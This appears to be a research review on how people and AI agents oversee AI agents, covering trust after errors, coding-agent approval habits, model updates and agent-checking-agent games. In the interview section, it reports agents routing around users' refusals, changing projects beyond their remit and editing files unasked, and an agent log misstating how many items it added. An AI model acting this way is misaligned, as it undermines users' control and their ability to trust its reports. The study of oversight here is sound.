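Without feedback, an overseer's main clue to an error is that the AI contradicts something she believes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) measured how people react to such contradictions. In each of 160 rounds, 377 US residents looked at a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw an AI assistant's judgment of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. About half received information about the AI's training and accuracy.

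Participants shifted their estimates furthest towards the AI's when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them. They shifted less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when they had been confident and the AI agreed. For each extra 10 percentage points of disagreement, they shifted about 3 points further.

Anyone with a fixed view of the AI's accuracy should do the opposite. Suppose its recommendations are right 80% of the time, and it classifies someone as probably over 21. By Bayes' rule, a participant who started at 50% should move up 30 points, to 80%. One who started at 5% should move up only 12 points, to 17%, because the AI has probably made a mistake.

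The pattern held for both right and wrong recommendations, and it also held when Kovach and colleagues split the data by round. Participants therefore showed little sign of treating an implausible recommendation as an error. They may have had good reason not to, since age is hard to judge from a photograph, and people who set a slider to 5% may be less sure than that figure implies. They did not simply adopt the AI's answer, since they moved only 7 points towards it on average. But these results give little reason to expect that people will notice an AI error merely because it conflicts with their own opinion.

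### Errors in an agent's work

An AI agent works through many steps, so its user has more to check than a single answer. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps as it works. Each employee ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. One employee read in the log that the agent had added three items to the shopping cart and believed this, although the agent had added only two.

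In a later study with 12 participants, a new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. These estimates are imprecise with so few people, but they suggest that a display shouldn't be judged by how quickly or confidently people use it.

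Some of an agent's influence never produces a visible error. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with a coding agent. The experimenters randomised which option the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If each option were equally likely to be chosen, they would agree with the agent by chance at most half the time. These decisions had more than one reasonable answer, so an analyst who deferred to the agent might never see a sign that she should have thought about it more.

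### How people supervise coding agents

As users of coding agents gain experience, they check less in advance and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users did so in around 9%.

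Anthropic suggests that new users approve each action, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something needs correcting. This is plausible because someone who can reject a bad action beforehand seldom has to interrupt. The rise in interruptions among experienced users therefore may not reflect closer monitoring.

These figures do not measure how users respond to an error. Automatic approval could rise steadily with experience even if each visible error reduced it for several days, as long as it recovered afterwards. People who gave up on the agent after a bad experience would also be missing from the group with 750 sessions, which could make users look more forgiving than they are. The number of interruptions is also not a count of the errors that users caught. In a sample of 500,000, which Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections,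 17% came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had received enough help. To measure the effect of an error, the company would have to follow the same users before and after they saw one, and compare them with similar users who had not seen one.

The product has also changed since Anthropic collected the figures. At that time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on three of its subscription plans would by default run in a mode that uses an automated classifier. Many users now start without manual approval, so letting the agent act without it is weaker evidence that a user trusts the agent.

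For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Some interviewees described being surprised by what an agent did. One had refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and tried another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Another had given an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others as well. A third found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's documentation without being asked.

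These examples do not show how common such surprises are or how long people stay more careful afterwards. The researchers dropped a survey question about unexpected behaviour because its fixed answers seemed too restrictive. Practitioners did report how they generally adjust their attention. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 63.6% said they looked more closely at unexpected requests, and 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary. But 31.8% said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time. People may not remember their own habits accurately, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

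One interviewee said that other people's "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious, so people can react to errors they have only heard about. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring as the requests became familiar. A third described abandoning review almost entirely when a deadline was three hours away. If deadlines typically have this effect, an overseer could remember a recent error and still not check for the next one.

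Practitioners can also limit what the agent can do, which most laboratory operators could not. About half (50.5%) set constraints in advance, such as directories the agent may not touch. The interviewee whose agent found another route kept backups and a version history of the code in order to undo mistakes. After an error, someone might therefore narrow an agent's permissions without changing how often she checks its work, and a study that measured only trust and checking would miss her response.

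### How trust asymmetry affects oversight

Whether a sharp fall in trust helps an overseer depends on what she does while her trust is low. Suppose checking an agent's output takes two minutes and always exposes an error, and missing an error loses her an hour. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 30. An overseer who started with no opinion of the agent and learned without bias would stop checking after 29 correct outputs. If a visible failure came after 40 correct outputs in total, her estimate of the chance of an error would rise from 2.4% to 4.7%, and she would start checking again. She would stop after 18 more correct outputs, or after 47 if she counted the failure as two.

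If she counts the failure double, she makes 29 extra checks, which take about an hour. If the failure was a sign of a lasting fault and one output in ten is now wrong, those checks should catch about three errors and save nearly three hours. If only one output in a hundred is wrong, they save about 17 minutes, less than the time they take. Overreacting to a failure therefore helps her only if the agent has become much worse than its record.

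An operator might also stop using the agent after the failure. Her distrust is then hard to correct, because she sees none of the successes that would restore her trust. If the agent was good, she may never learn of her mistake, whereas someone who trusts an agent too much will probably see it fail eventually. The bettors who stayed cautious after seeing confidently wrong answers kept getting feedback, but their trust still did not recover during the session.

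The remaining possibility is that checking fades before trust returns. In the coding-agent experiment, the benefit of a visible failure may have disappeared after a single correct task, although the evidence is weak. An overseer might then still say she doesn't trust the agent, but accept its next mistake. Doubt and light monitoring were both common in the survey by Salerno and colleagues: 62.6% of practitioners had doubted whether agents did what they claimed, and 40.2% sometimes let agents run with little active monitoring. These could be mostly different people.

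### After a model update

A user's experience with an agent comes from particular versions of it, so that experience becomes a less reliable guide when the developer replaces the underlying model. She may keep avoiding tasks that the old version often failed at, even though the new one does them well. Or she may trust the new version because the old one was reliable, and accept new kinds of error without checking.

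She may also check for the wrong errors. Suppose the old version made mistakes in 5% of tasks, always with dates, and she learned to check every date. The new version makes mistakes in only 2%, always with currency conversions. She keeps checking dates and finds nothing wrong, so her trust rises. The agent makes fewer errors, but undetected errors have gone from zero to 2% of tasks. Students in the life-support experiments faced the same problem when they had learned to watch for missed alarms and then encountered a wrong diagnosis.

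A sensible response is to give old evidence less weight without discarding it. An unbiased learner who has seen 199 successes and one failure puts an agent's reliability at 99.0%, and another failure would lower that by only half a percentage point. If the agent is then updated and she counts each result from the old version as a tenth of a result, her estimate falls to 95%, and a failure by the new version lowers it by four points. Successes would also move her estimate more than before, so she would learn faster whether the new version was better or worse.

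There is little direct evidence of what people do after an update. Anthropic found that the 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, with no sharp jumps when it released new models. Heavy users do not seem to have become cautious again after each release. But the longest 0.1% of turns are a poor guide to how most users behave, and turn length also depends on the task's difficulty and the agent's speed.

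### AI agents that check other agents

Organisations increasingly have one AI agent check another's work, so the checking agent's reaction to errors also matters. *Trust Between AI Agents* measured such reactions in a game where four agents had to assemble a four-part password. Each agent knew one part and could pay a coin to check a teammate's. An agent that submitted a wrong password died, and if nobody submitted a password, the game eliminated an agent at random. Three agents ran the model under test, while the fourth followed a script that made it right or wrong in particular games. The table shows how often each model checked its teammates, compared with a version that could not remember earlier games.

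| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The first four models learned to check a reliable partner much less. The paper concludes that trust recovered more slowly after a failure than it had first grown. Three of the four models fit this conclusion, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 on average checked no more after an early failure than it did with a perfect partner. A failure in the first game also came before the models had built any trust, so it delayed the growth of trust rather than testing its recovery. When the partner failed in the fourth and fifth games instead, Opus averaged 2.5 checks and Sonnet 2.9,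 both more than with a perfect partner.

Two failures in a row had a more lasting effect on which teammate the models checked than two failures spread apart, but the total number of checks was almost the same. When the partner failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at that partner, compared with 24% when the failures came in games one and five. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Simply counting failures would not produce such a difference, because an unbiased learner who saw every result would estimate the partner's average reliability at 58% with adjacent failures and 61% with scattered ones, and the two estimates would be identical from the sixth game on.

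The paper suggests that two failures in a row form a pattern that makes the partner seem unreliable, while scattered failures do not. Timing may also matter. When the two consecutive failures came after three good games, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at the partner, a smaller share than with scattered failures, although that average includes the three games before anything went wrong. Each of these conditions had only ten runs. People who supervise AI might react similarly to a cluster of errors, but a game between language models cannot establish that.

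The game also illustrates the harm of never trusting. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost six times a game even when its partner was always right. It had the lowest score in every condition, and in the conditions with failures, 99% of its agents' deaths happened because nobody had submitted a password. In this game, checking cost coins and delay was deadly, so heavy checking may not be harmful under other rules. But the result shows that a requirement to check everything can backfire when late decisions do serious harm.

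### What could help

Prompt feedback on missed errors is the best supported of the available measures. In an experiment that randomly assigned feedback, it made students rely less on an assistant that had been wrong. The programmers improved after seeing their misses, while the nurses and physicians showed no sign of improving. This suggests that feedback works best when people also have a practical way to check the next output. None of these studies tested whether the benefit lasts for months in an ordinary job.

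To give such feedback, an organisation first has to find the errors its overseers missed. It could have someone thoroughly check a random sample of the work the overseers accepted. If 10 of 500 outputs contain an undetected error, a sample of 50 has about a 65% chance of including at least one. The sample size would not depend on how much anyone trusted the agent, so this checking would not decrease during a long run of success. The studies of AI systems discussed here did not test whether random checks keep overseers alert.

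Another common idea is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. The students with the AI assistant and the participants who judged faces all did this, and many gave way to wrong advice anyway. Recording an answer first may still be worthwhile, because people who have not committed to one may not notice a disagreement.

Training with deliberate failures helped operators of diagnostic aids, but mainly with the kind of failure they had practised. This training is untested for people who supervise AI agents, as is repeating checks after every model update. Those checks should include tasks that the old version did well, because the new version may fail at them.

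Salerno and colleagues suggest that agents' permission requests state whether an action can be undone, and that developers not assume a user who keeps clicking "allow" wants future requests approved automatically. They cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, and many of those approvals may reflect fatigue. In their survey, 57.9% of practitioners wanted lasting records of what agents had done and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions. These preferences do not prove that the changes would help people catch errors. Limits on what an agent can damage still work when the overseer has stopped paying attention.

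Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long-term use of AI agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them. They recommend deliberate pauses at important points in an agent's work, training in recognising fatigue, and rotation of overseers. These are untested proposals from a position paper. Rotation could have a drawback if the person who has just seen the agent fail hands over to someone who hasn't, so an organisation that tries it should at least pass on a record of recent errors.
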